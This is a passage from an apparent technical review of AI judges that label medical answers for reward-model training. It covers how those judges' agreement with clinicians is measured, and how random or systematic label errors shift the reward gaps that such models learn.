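The two judges that agreed most with the physicians gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. The two that agreed least abstained most, but their abstention rates did not rise consistently with difficulty. Gemma 3 4B's rate peaked at 7.65% on the second-easiest of the four groups of questions. Only GPT-5 Nano abstained consistently more often as questions got harder, and it seldom abstained even on the hardest ones.

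Several features of the study weaken the result. The researchers ran the judges with little or no extended reasoning. Having the reference answer may also have made the judges less likely to abstain, although the physicians had the same reference and still abstained. The physicians also differed considerably in how often they abstained and which questions they considered hard. Still, if a developer had relied on Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4 Mini to refer doubtful cases to a physician, neither would have referred any, including the cases it got wrong.

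Even when AI judges abstain, they may not do so on the answers a developer would want to discard. In general-knowledge experiments by Feng and colleagues, between 79% and 89% of the answers that judges labeled impossible to judge were correct, so discarding them would remove mostly good answers.

The usual format for preference labels does not let the judge abstain. In the procedure of Lee and colleagues, the judge must put its probability on "1" or "2". The *TrustJudge* prompt adds a tie, but a tie means that the two answers are equally good, not that the judge doesn't know which is better. A soft label of 0.50 for each answer has the same defect, because it trains the reward model to give the warning about bleeding and the assurance of safety the same score.

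## How closely AI judges agree with clinicians

AI judges seldom indicate which of their verdicts are doubtful, so anyone deciding how far to trust one has to compare its verdicts with those of clinicians. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which an AI judge assessed medical material, only seven of them published before 2025. Where researchers compared the judge with experts, agreement ranged from near-perfect to no better than chance. The spread comes partly from the judges and their tasks and partly from the statistic used to measure agreement.

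### What an agreement figure measures

Suppose an AI judge and a panel of physicians check the same 1,000 answers to patients' questions. The physicians find 50 of them dangerous. The judge flags 20 of those 50 and wrongly flags 19 safe answers. The judge and the physicians agree on 20 dangerous answers and 931 safe ones, so their raw agreement is 95.1%.

Most of that agreement would have happened anyway, because nearly all the answers are safe. The judge flags 39 answers in total. If it had picked those 39 at random, it would still have agreed with the physicians on

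0.05 × 0.039 + 0.95 × 0.961 = 0.915

of the answers. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.951 − 0.915) / (1 − 0.915), or about 0.42.

Sensitivity is the share of the dangerous answers that the judge catches, and here it is 20 out of 50, or 40%. A judge can thus agree with physicians 95% of the time and miss three in five of the answers that could hurt someone. Two other imaginary judges, given the same 1,000 answers, show how badly raw agreement can rank the candidates:

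| Judge | Dangerous answers caught (of 50) | Safe answers wrongly flagged (of 950) | Raw agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 20 | 19 | 95.1% | 0.42 | 40% |
| Approves every answer | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 | 0% |
| Flags freely | 45 | 60 | 93.5% | 0.55 | 90% |

Most hospitals would want the judge that flags freely, even though it has the lowest raw agreement of the three. Kappa ranks the three more sensibly, but it still gives a needless warning and a missed danger equal weight.

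Raw agreement also depends on the share of dangerous answers. If half of the 1,000 answers were dangerous, the first judge, with the same error rates, would catch 200 of the 500 dangerous answers and wrongly flag 10 of the 500 safe ones. Its agreement would drop to 69%. An agreement rate from one set of answers is therefore a poor predictor of agreement on another set unless the share of dangerous answers is similar.

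*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) reports results much like those in the invented case. It tested how well an AI system detected false statements in 100 summaries of patients' questions, where 10 of the summaries contained one. The paper reports 93% accuracy and 65% sensitivity, but the 65% is the average of the share of false summaries the system caught and the share of sound ones it passed. The system raised no false alarms, so all seven of its errors were missed falsehoods, and it caught only 3 out of 10. Kappa is about 0.44. The accuracy and sensitivity figures alone make the system look much better than it is, though ten cases are too few for a precise estimate.

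### The range of published results

Thirteen of the studies that Li and colleagues examined report a raw agreement rate between judge and experts, ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83. Ten report Cohen's kappa, ranging from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. Another set of 13 reports a correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69.

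These measures capture different kinds of agreement. Correlation shows whether the judge ranks answers in the same order as the experts. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than the experts do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same mark. That would not harm preference labels, but it could distort a rubric reward. One study in the review has a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data, which can happen when most items fall into one category.

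The median of 0.83 covers only the 13 studies that used this measure, each on a different task. Li and colleagues did not calculate a pooled estimate because the tasks, judges and reference standards varied so much. The review also found fewer studies on treatment and safety, which include questions like the one about warfarin. Of 54 studies on support for clinical decisions, 19 concerned diagnosis or screening, 8 treatment, and 5 clinical safety and quality.

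Good agreement on ordinary material can also drop sharply when the material is altered. In one study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, checked medical concepts and agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.78. On concepts the researchers had altered, its kappa was 0.24.

### Choosing the better of two texts

Most of the figures above come from judges that graded one text at a time. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to standard RLAIF because its judge, GPT-4 Turbo (a 2023 model), compared pairs of medical summaries. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries from patients' questions, answers to health questions and conversations between patients and doctors. Four medical experts compared the same 246 pairs, and both they and the judge could choose either summary or declare a tie. The judge read each pair in both orders, and if its preference changed, the result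 counted as a tie.

GPT-4 Turbo agreed with at least one of the four experts on 83% of pairs and with the majority on about 51%.

The higher figure, 83%, is weak evidence of skill, because with three possible verdicts and four experts who often disagree, almost any verdict will match at least one expert. If the judge and the experts had all chosen at random, the judge would have matched at least one expert 80% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.80). Real experts don't choose at random, so the true chance level was lower. The judge agreed with individual experts between 37% and 51% of the time.

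The lower figure is also hard to interpret because the experts often disagreed with each other, which limits how closely a judge can agree with their majority. All four experts gave the same verdict on only 19% of pairs, and at least three did so on 54%. The average kappa between two experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets.

When ties are left out, the overall results were nevertheless similar, with GPT-4 Turbo preferring the Llama 2 summary in 65.9% of pairs and the experts in 68.3%. They disagreed on one of the two sets of patients' questions, where the judge favoured Llama 2 (60%) and the experts favoured GPT-3.5 (55%). A judge can rank two models correctly despite many wrong verdicts, provided that the errors roughly cancel out. But RLAIF uses each verdict as a training label, so a correct ranking is not evidence that the labels are correct.

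Chen and colleagues also had two people without medical training judge the shorter texts together. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them on 64% of pairs and with the experts on 51%. The confidence intervals overlap, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the researchers' suspicion that feedback from non-experts had shaped the model's preferences. If they are right, a model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels would learn to write what lay readers like.

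The criteria in this study were coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Only consistency has much to do with accuracy, and a reader can check it against the source text. The study therefore can't show how often GPT-4 Turbo would prefer the wrong advice about a drug.

### Applying criteria and finding omissions

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 synthetic conversations about health, each with its own rubric written by clinicians. OpenAI compared several possible judges with clinicians applying the same criteria, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the clinicians most closely, as DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. The comparison supports using GPT-4.1 to check whether an answer contains a stated item, but it does not show whether GPT-4.1 would have identified that item without the rubric.

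DeLucia and colleagues tested judges on that harder task: deciding whether an answer to a patient was complete, meaning that it left out nothing whose absence could lead to an unsafe decision or a delay in care. In the first of two datasets, MedExpert, practising clinicians had marked each omission and its likely harm in 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and the mental health of young adults. By that standard, 34% of the answers were incomplete. The second dataset was a selection of 1,281 HealthBench conversations, of which 77% had incomplete answers. No clinician had graded those answers directly. GPT-4.1 produced the verdicts by applying the clinicians' criteria, so the MedExpert results are the better test of agreement with clinicians.

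The judges were Llama 3.3 70B; OpenBioLLM-70B, a related model with medical training; and GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, where guessing gives 0.5. On MedExpert, the best combination of judge and instructions reached 0.56. On HealthBench, the best combination reached 0.66, excluding one set-up in which the judges were given the clinicians' criteria. Medical training gave OpenBioLLM no advantage.

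Sensitivity alone gives a misleading picture of these judges. GPT-5 Mini, using a model-written checklist for each MedExpert question, caught nearly every incomplete answer. But only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, the same share as in the whole dataset, so it was flagging almost everything. Llama, using a simple three-point scale, caught none. Worked examples made the judges flag more answers but did not make them much better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a clinic would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

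In an earlier study, Diekmann and colleagues (2025) found that OpenBioLLM-70B agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on whether an answer had missing content. DeLucia and colleagues, who review that work, used the same kind of three-point scale and measured an AUC of 0.50 for this model, which caught about 1% of the incomplete answers. The two studies used different questions and annotators, but a judge that hardly ever reports an omission will agree with annotators very often if most of the answers have no serious omission.

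DeLucia and colleagues then looked at the reasons behind shared verdicts. Where judge and clinician had both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in 24.6% of cases, overlapped partly in 45.2% and named entirely different omissions in 30.2%. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer did not advise against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge objected that it did not say when to stop exercising and seek care, or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia that rule the exercise out. Both objections seem reasonable, but this case would count towards the agreement rate even though the judge missed the clinician's concern. Where the judge had wrongly passed an answer, it showed no awareness of the clinician's concern in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the instructions. GPT-5 Mini sorted the reasons, guided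 by a few cases that the researchers had sorted by hand, so these percentages are themselves an AI judge's estimates.

A preference label can be correct even if the judge chose the answer for the wrong reason. In the warfarin pair, a judge might prefer Answer B just because it tells the patient to phone someone, without taking bleeding into account. That label would be correct, but the same judge would probably also prefer an answer that told the patient to phone the pharmacy about delivery times.

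### Answers that should have expressed doubt

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, studied a more recent group of judges: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. He took 50 HealthBench conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message and had the four models answer what was left. A good answer would notice the gap, ask about it or qualify its advice. The same four models then judged all 200 answers. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians judged 50 of them without knowing which model wrote each answer or how the AI judges had voted.

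The AI judges rated 66% (Grok) to 84% (GPT-5.5) of those 50 answers as responding appropriately to the missing information, while the two independent clinicians rated 52% and 70% as doing so. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was significantly more lenient than the other.

Lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain why the models tended to approve answers that a careful physician thought too confident. The same models scored between 92% and 96% on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

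The study is small, and its author works for a company and served as one of the raters. The automatic deletions were also crude. Of the 33 shortened prompts behind the 50 answers, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered properly. Afrasyab repeated the comparison on the 28 answers to clinical questions that he judged to be missing relevant information. The gap between the judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 percentage points, so the faulty prompts don't seem to have caused it.

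### Why the results differ

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more favourable results. Six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions. Physicians had written a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B had written the rest. Three of the six rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rated the answers using nearly the same written instructions. On correctness and relevance, it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, and in some comparisons better.

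The favourable and unfavourable results compare as follows:

| What the judge had to do | Judge | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score multiple-choice questions based on guidelines | Four models combined, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 | 96% agreement | Li and colleagues |
| Assess the quality of medical images | GPT-4o | Kappa 0.88 | Li and colleagues |
| Rate correctness and relevance of answers to patients | GPT-4o | Similar to agreement among physicians | Bologna and colleagues |
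| Match biomedical terms, with four possible labels | GPT-5.2 | 66% agreement | Li and colleagues |
| Rate counselling replies on five aspects of safety | GPT-4o | Correlation 0.48 | Li and colleagues |
| Choose the better of two summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | 51% agreement with the expert majority | Chen and colleagues |
| Recognise incomplete answers | Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B, GPT-5 Mini | AUC 0.49 to 0.66 | DeLucia and colleagues |
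| Recognise overconfident answers | Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Approved 66% to 84%; clinicians approved 52% and 70% | Afrasyab |

AI judges tend to agree well with experts when the task is narrow and the criteria for a correct answer are already written down. Li and colleagues cite a study in which a judge checked 13,290 statements about patients' hospital stays and agreed with experts 89% of the time. Another study found 73% agreement in mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective. Szymanski and colleagues (2025), cited by Bologna and colleagues, also found fairly low agreement between an AI judge and experts in dietetics and mental health. Agreement doesn't depend only on the subject, though, since DeepSeek-R1's scores had a 0.94 correlation with experts' scores on one part of a detailed rubric for psychosocial safety.

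Research on clinical summaries shows a similar pattern. Croxford and colleagues (2025) found strong agreement between AI judges and human evaluators, using a rubric designed for clinical documents. Vasilev and colleagues, however, found that judges were bad at assessing redundancy, coherence and grammar, and at detecting false statements. BERTScore, an older automatic measure of text similarity, sometimes matched the experts' ratings more closely than the judges did. Li and colleagues, who review both studies, think judges are more informative when the rubric fits the specific kind of document.

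Giving judges the answer also helps, as it did in the finance experiment of Krumdick and colleagues. When DeLucia and colleagues gave judges the clinicians' own criteria, in a set-up excluded from their main results, the judges' AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. This is partly circular, since GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the verdicts. The result shows that different models apply a given list of criteria in much the same way, but not that clinicians would apply it as the models do.

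Agreement also depends on the criterion. Bologna and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed less with the physicians on whether an answer communicated risks, which requires the rater to notice omissions, than on whether it was correct.

The favourable result on correctness also calls for caution because Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa. This statistic sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible ratings, however lopsided the actual ratings are. The judge in the 1,000-answer example, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, would have a Randolph's kappa of (0.951 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.90. Physicians gave both models' answers average correctness scores above 0.9 out of 1, so a judge that approved almost everything would have agreed with them well. The result shows that GPT-4o rarely objected to good answers, but not how many bad ones it found.

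These studies give only limited evidence that newer judges do much better than older ones. GPT-5.2 had the lowest raw agreement in the review, 66%, while the much older GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.88 on images, but the tasks were too different to show which model is the better judge. Comparisons within a single study are fairer. DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and the older Llama 3.3 rate completeness on the same five-point scale. GPT-5 Mini's AUC was 0.66 on HealthBench and 0.56 on MedExpert, compared with 0.65 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3. The gap was larger in the German exam study by Philipp and colleagues, where the best judge had about twice the kappa of the weakest. Those judges had a reference answer, which a more capable model may make better use of. Later models may also find omissions better than any tested so far.

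In a study by Williams and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, AI judges performed worse and cost more in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, than in English. An agreement rate measured on English answers therefore may not hold for other languages.

Nobody has yet properly separated the effects of a narrow task, a reference and a factual criterion. Narrow tasks usually come with the other two, so a high score on a narrow task could be due to any of the three. Li and colleagues know of no large study that varies the judge's design and sources while keeping the clinical task the same.

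### When physicians disagree too

Physicians also disagree with each other, which is a natural objection to the poor results. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, agreement among physicians on whole answers was 0.74 for correctness and 0.71 for relevance, but 0.24 for the communication of risks. In Chen and colleagues' study, experts hardly agreed on the pairs of summaries. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research on second opinions that could not always establish which of two physicians had been more accurate.

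Physicians can also share a bias. Bologna and colleagues' raters gave physician-written answers an average of 0.78 for correctness when judging whole answers, but 0.99 when judging the same answers one sentence at a time. The physicians' answers were shorter than the models', and the researchers suspect that the raters partly mistook length for correctness. An AI judge with the same bias would have agreed more closely with the raters and so looked more reliable.

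The fair comparison is between an AI judge and an individual physician. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a study of hospital discharge summaries, does this well. It takes the majority vote of seven physicians as its standard. To measure how well one physician does, it compares each with the majority of the other six and averages the seven results. The AI judges must then come within a preset margin of that average. Philipp and colleagues made a similar comparison with ten physicians, and their best AI judge almost matched the average physician.

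By this test, disagreement among humans does excuse some AI judges. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the expert majority 51% of the time, but two experts agree so little with each other that this doesn't prove it incompetent. It chose one summary when all four experts chose the other on only 7 of the 246 pairs. These cases, which Chen and colleagues attribute largely to missed clinical nuances, are much stronger evidence of error than the other disagreements.

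Two physicians could disagree about whether the patient on warfarin should get another antibiotic or take co-trimoxazole with a lower warfarin dose and extra blood tests, so a judge could reasonably side with either. But informed physicians would agree that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, so low agreement on treatment choices does not excuse a judge that prefers Answer A.

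It also fails when a judge's disagreements all run in one direction. Afrasyab's figures make it possible to separate leniency from ordinary differences of opinion. The stricter clinician found 24 of the 50 answers overconfident and the more lenient one found 15. The reported rates and error counts imply the following:

| Rater | Caught, of the 24 flagged by the stricter clinician | Caught, of the 15 flagged by the more lenient clinician |
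|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15 | 10 |
| More lenient clinician | 13 | – |
| Stricter clinician | – | 13 |

Judged against the stricter clinician's verdicts, Gemini and Grok did about as well as the other clinician, while GPT-5.5 and Claude caught far fewer of the flagged answers. Judged against the more lenient clinician's verdicts, all four AI judges missed more flagged answers than the stricter clinician did. The two clinicians often disagreed about which answers to flag (their kappa was only 0.47), but this doesn't explain GPT-5.5's leniency. GPT-5.5 passed nine answers that the more lenient clinician had flagged and flagged only two that the clinician had passed. Grok's disagreements with the same clinician were more even, at five and seven, and look much more like an ordinary difference of opinion. With only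 50 answers, a few changed verdicts would alter these comparisons.

Leniency matters more in an AI judge than in a single physician because the judge can produce many more labels. If ten physicians share the labelling, some will be strict and others lenient, and these tendencies will partly offset one another. A single AI judge may label every pair in the training set. Suppose it agrees with the majority of physicians on 90% of 1,000 answers, as often as a typical physician does. The physician's 100 disagreements might be 50 too strict and 50 too lenient, while the judge's might be 5 too strict and 95 too lenient. The two would have the same agreement rate and quite possibly similar kappas, but only the judge would consistently reward answers that sound more certain than they should.

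## How label errors enter the reward model

Two AI judges can agree with physicians equally often, yet their labels can produce very different reward models. The Bradley-Terry fit turns the share of labels that favour one answer over another into a difference in reward between them. Random errors shrink that difference, while errors that recur on one kind of question can reverse it and give the wrong answer the higher reward.

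### Random errors

Suppose a fully informed rater would prefer one answer to another with probability p, and the judge reverses a fraction e of its verdicts for reasons unrelated to the question. A label can favour the first answer in two ways. Either the rater would have chosen that answer and the verdict stands, or the rater would have chosen the other one and the judge reverses it. Adding the two gives

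probability that the label favours the first answer = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If a fraction e of the labels is flipped at random, the probability that one response is labeled better than another moves toward one half, and its distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 20% of labels flipped, a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.62, and the fitted reward gap between the two responses falls from 0.85 to 0.49.

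For a pair with a clear right answer, such as the warfarin pair, p is 1 and a share 1 − e of the labels favours that answer. The fitted gap is then

gap = ln((1 − e) / e)

| Labels flipped | Share favouring the right answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

As long as the judge flips fewer than half the labels, the reward model still scores the right answer above the wrong one. At 50%, the labels carry no information about which answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loss that corrects for a known flip rate, but this correction also fails at 50%.

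These figures assume plenty of labels. The reward model fits one set of weights to many similar pairs, which has much the same effect as taking a majority vote among their labels. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time for five nearly identical pairs and about 0.04% of the time for 25. A reward model can therefore be more accurate than the judge whose labels it was trained on, provided the judge's errors are random.

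### Systematic errors

Now take a medical dataset in which 5% of the pairs concern drug interactions and every pair has a clear right answer. Judge R errs at random on 8.75% of pairs, whatever the subject. Judge S errs on only 5% of ordinary pairs, but it knows little about interactions and picks the wrong answer in 80% of those. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0875

Both judges are therefore right 91.25% of the time. A reward model that fits their labels exactly learns the following gaps between the right answer and the wrong one:

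| | Judge R | Judge S |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 91.25% | 91.25% |
| Wrong labels, ordinary pairs | 8.75% | 5% |
| Wrong labels, drug interactions | 8.75% | 80% |
| Fitted gap, ordinary pairs | 2.34 | 2.94 |
| Fitted gap, drug interactions | 2.34 | −1.39 |

Judge S's labels produce the better reward model for 95% of the data, but that model ranks answers backwards on the rest, which are interactions. There it scores the wrong answer 1.39 points above the right one, the same lead that the ignorant judge's soft label gave Answer A in the warfarin example. Policy training can then amplify that lead.

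Collecting more labels from Judge S doesn't lower its error rate on interactions. In a set of 10,000 labels, about 400 of the 500 on interactions are wrong, and in a set of 100,000, about 4,000 of the 5,000 are wrong. The larger set reduces the sampling error in that 80% error rate from about 3.5 percentage points to 1.1, so the reward model fits the wrong value more precisely.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the general form of this argument, using human raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose preference probability has moved from p to p + δ, the probability across all labels becomes p + fδ. Independent deviations that average zero cancel out as labels accumulate, but fδ stays the same size. Moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.53 changes the fitted reward gap by 0.12, which is small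 for one pair but gives a steady advantage if it recurs across a class of prompts. The paper offers a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and no measurements, but the algebra also applies to AI raters.

With a single AI judge, f is 1 because every label in the affected class comes from the same source. If a second judge that was always right about interactions supplied half the labels in that class, the share favouring the right answer would rise from 0.20 to 0.60 and the gap would become +0.41. A second judge that lacked the same knowledge as the first would leave the share and the gap unchanged.

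The figure of −1.39 assumes that the reward model can score interactions separately from other subjects. In practice it uses the same weights for all subjects. If answers with a warning win on most ordinary pairs, the reward model may give Answer B some credit for its warning, which would make the gap less negative or even positive. Labels on interactions can also affect scores in neighbouring subjects, such as doses for patients with kidney disease. The formula therefore shows only where the labels push the gap, and the size of the reversal in a real system has to be measured.

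Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* for reward models trained on scores for single answers. They let the error rate vary by example and show that wrong labels dominate training where the rate is high. They list hallucination and lack of ability in AI judges among the causes of wrong labels. Their method discards labels that conflict with those of similar examples, and they concede that it may fail when errors form a consistent pattern. In Judge S's interaction class, where only 20% of the labels are right, most of the labels it discarded would be correct.

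### Losing the judge's reasoning

A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even from correct labels, because distillation passes on the judge's verdicts without the reasons for them. For each pair, the reward model receives only the question, the two answers and the label. A knowledgeable judge may have preferred Answer B because of the drug interaction, but judging by the label alone, Answer B could have won because it warns of bleeding, is short, hedges or sends the patient to the prescriber.

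A reward model trained on a judge's labels may get new questions wrong that the judge would have got right. Suppose it has learned from many pairs of answers about drug interactions that answers advising a call to the prescriber are preferred. A pregnant woman then asks whether she can have the inactivated flu vaccine. One answer says it is safe and recommended in pregnancy, and another says to wait until she has spoken to her doctor. The judge would have preferred the first answer, but the reward model may prefer the second. Labels from a judge that lacks knowledge of interactions can have a similar effect. If that judge preferred long, confident answers about interactions, the reward model may favour such answers on other questions too, including ones the judge would have labelled correctly.

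The reward model has some medical knowledge from its pretraining and may connect the label with the bleeding risk. But relying on a stylistic cue that predicts the labels equally well would lower the loss just as much.

Random label errors appear to make reward models rely more on stylistic cues such as length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of 160,800 human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, after swapping a known share of the labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. This is probably because a model can learn a preference for length from very noisy labels but needs cleaner ones to learn finer differences in content. Even at 0.29, the correlation is modest, so length explains only a small part of the variation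 in scores.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a related problem in agents that take actions rather than generate text. Noisy labels and irrelevant features together caused a large loss in performance. Compared with a reward learned from correct labels, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it in the situations that arose during reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would have chosen the worse reward.

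Direct scoring avoids this loss of information because the judge applies its own knowledge to each new answer. But the judge's factual errors remain. Judge S would still give most of the wrong answers on interactions a higher score, and any bias toward long or confident answers would directly affect the reward. Direct scoring also loses the averaging that makes a reward model resistant to random errors. Each mistaken rating reaches the policy directly, and random errors cancel out only over many training steps.

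### Experiments with corrupted labels

The derivation for random errors implies that flipping more labels should shrink the reward gap well before it changes the ranking. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies.

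That range makes the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A reward model with a best accuracy of 70% would score 55% if it kept 78.9% of that accuracy. The 78.9% came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, while every model kept at least 92% on a set of votes from the chatbot-comparison site LMSYS. The formula predicts no loss of accuracy with unlimited data, so the losses presumably reflect how much data each set provides and how clear its preferences were to begin with.

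Wu measured the gap directly and found that it halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for an 86-million-parameter model and 32.6% for a 2-billion-parameter one. The formula predicts halving at 25% for pairs that are nearly even and about 19% for pairs where p is 0.9, and both values lie between the two measurements. Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, although the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels.

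Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half the labels swapped chose answers no better than random picks, but the scores it gave them still rose as it had more answers to choose from. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test shows a loss relative to that model and not to independent human judgments.

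In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on human comparisons graded on a seven-point scale, from much worse to much better. They replaced a share of the labels, ranging up to 100%, with random points on the scale and tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of the total, because three of the seven points lie on the opposite side from any given preference. The second column below gives the percentage reversed at each level.

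| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | Average accuracy | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 |

The average declines slowly until no real labels remain, and then falls to about the level of guessing. The decline differs by category, with safety down 2 points and reasoning down 18 at 50% replacement. Reasoning then recovered at 75%. More noise can't explain that recovery, so individual figures in the table probably vary by several points from run to run.

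Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their reward model withstands systematic shift noise, which moves each rating one point up or down the scale. Average accuracy was between 0.808 and 0.846 even when the noise affected every label. This noise can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform if a judge consistently picked the wrong drug advice.

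Another of Wu's experiments, the closest test of concentrated errors, swapped 30% of the labels, chosen by reward gap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact, but swapping them on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%). The location of the errors thus mattered more than their number. An AI judge's errors are probably also concentrated in close pairs, where a wrong answer resembles a right one.

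Wu's result seems to conflict with *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which reports that flipping the 20% of labels with the lowest preference strength improved the reward model. The results probably differ because many of those labels were already wrong, so flipping corrected them, whereas Wu's swaps mostly replaced right labels with wrong ones.

None of these experiments reversed the labels on a single subject and then tested the reward model on that subject. The two-judge example therefore relies on the mathematics of how the reward model is fitted rather than on a direct test. Such a test would need only a labelled medical dataset and a way to pick out one class of question.

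### Noise in public preference datasets

The corruption in these experiments comes on top of whatever errors the datasets already contained. Pan and colleagues estimated those errors with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look inconsistent with the rest of the data:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.58% |
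| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 47.77% |

A flag is not a verified error, so the flags are not enough to conclude that AI labels are cleaner than most human ones. The count for HH-RLHF covers 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of pairs that Wu trained on, which suggests that the program examined each answer separately. Such a check may flag a good answer that lost to a better one, which would inflate the figures for datasets built from comparisons.

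The 6.09% for UltraFeedback may instead be too low, because a program that looks for inconsistent labels will miss a mistake that a judge always makes. In the two-judge example, such a program would have trouble finding Judge S's 400 wrong labels on interactions. A consistent error can also affect much of a dataset. Wu recounts that correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the winner in nearly half of all examples. People discovered the bug by reading examples months after the release.

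Agreement between human annotators gives another rough estimate of label error. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement for general instructions. If every pair had a right answer and two annotators erred independently at the same rate, 73% agreement would mean each was wrong about 16% of the time. Many of these pairs have no right answer, so some of the disagreement reflects taste.

Correcting suspected errors seems to help. *RLTHF* (2025) reports flipping the labels that a trained model disagreed with, which made up 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a summarisation dataset. Direct preference optimisation then brought larger gains with the flipped labels than with the originals, so the flips presumably corrected more labels than they spoiled. This works when most of the labels on a subject are right. If most are wrong, the model learns the error, and flipping the labels it disagrees with makes correct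 labels wrong.

### Why averages hide a reversed class

Suppose the reward model trained on Judge S's labels ranks every ordinary pair correctly and every interaction pair wrongly. It scores 95% on a benchmark with the same 5% of interaction pairs, 99% if they make up 1% of the benchmark, and 100% if there are none. Ranking a whole class of pairs wrongly lowers the score by no more than that class's share of the benchmark, however dangerous the answers in that class are.

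Developers often test a reward model on labels they held back from training, but here that test can mislead them. Judge S's own labels agree with this reward model on 95% of ordinary pairs and 80% of interactions, or 94.25% overall. Even if a reward model trained on Judge R's labels ranked every pair correctly, it would agree with Judge R's held-back labels only 91.25% of the time, because the other labels are random errors that no model can predict. The reward model with the reversed class therefore scores higher on this test.

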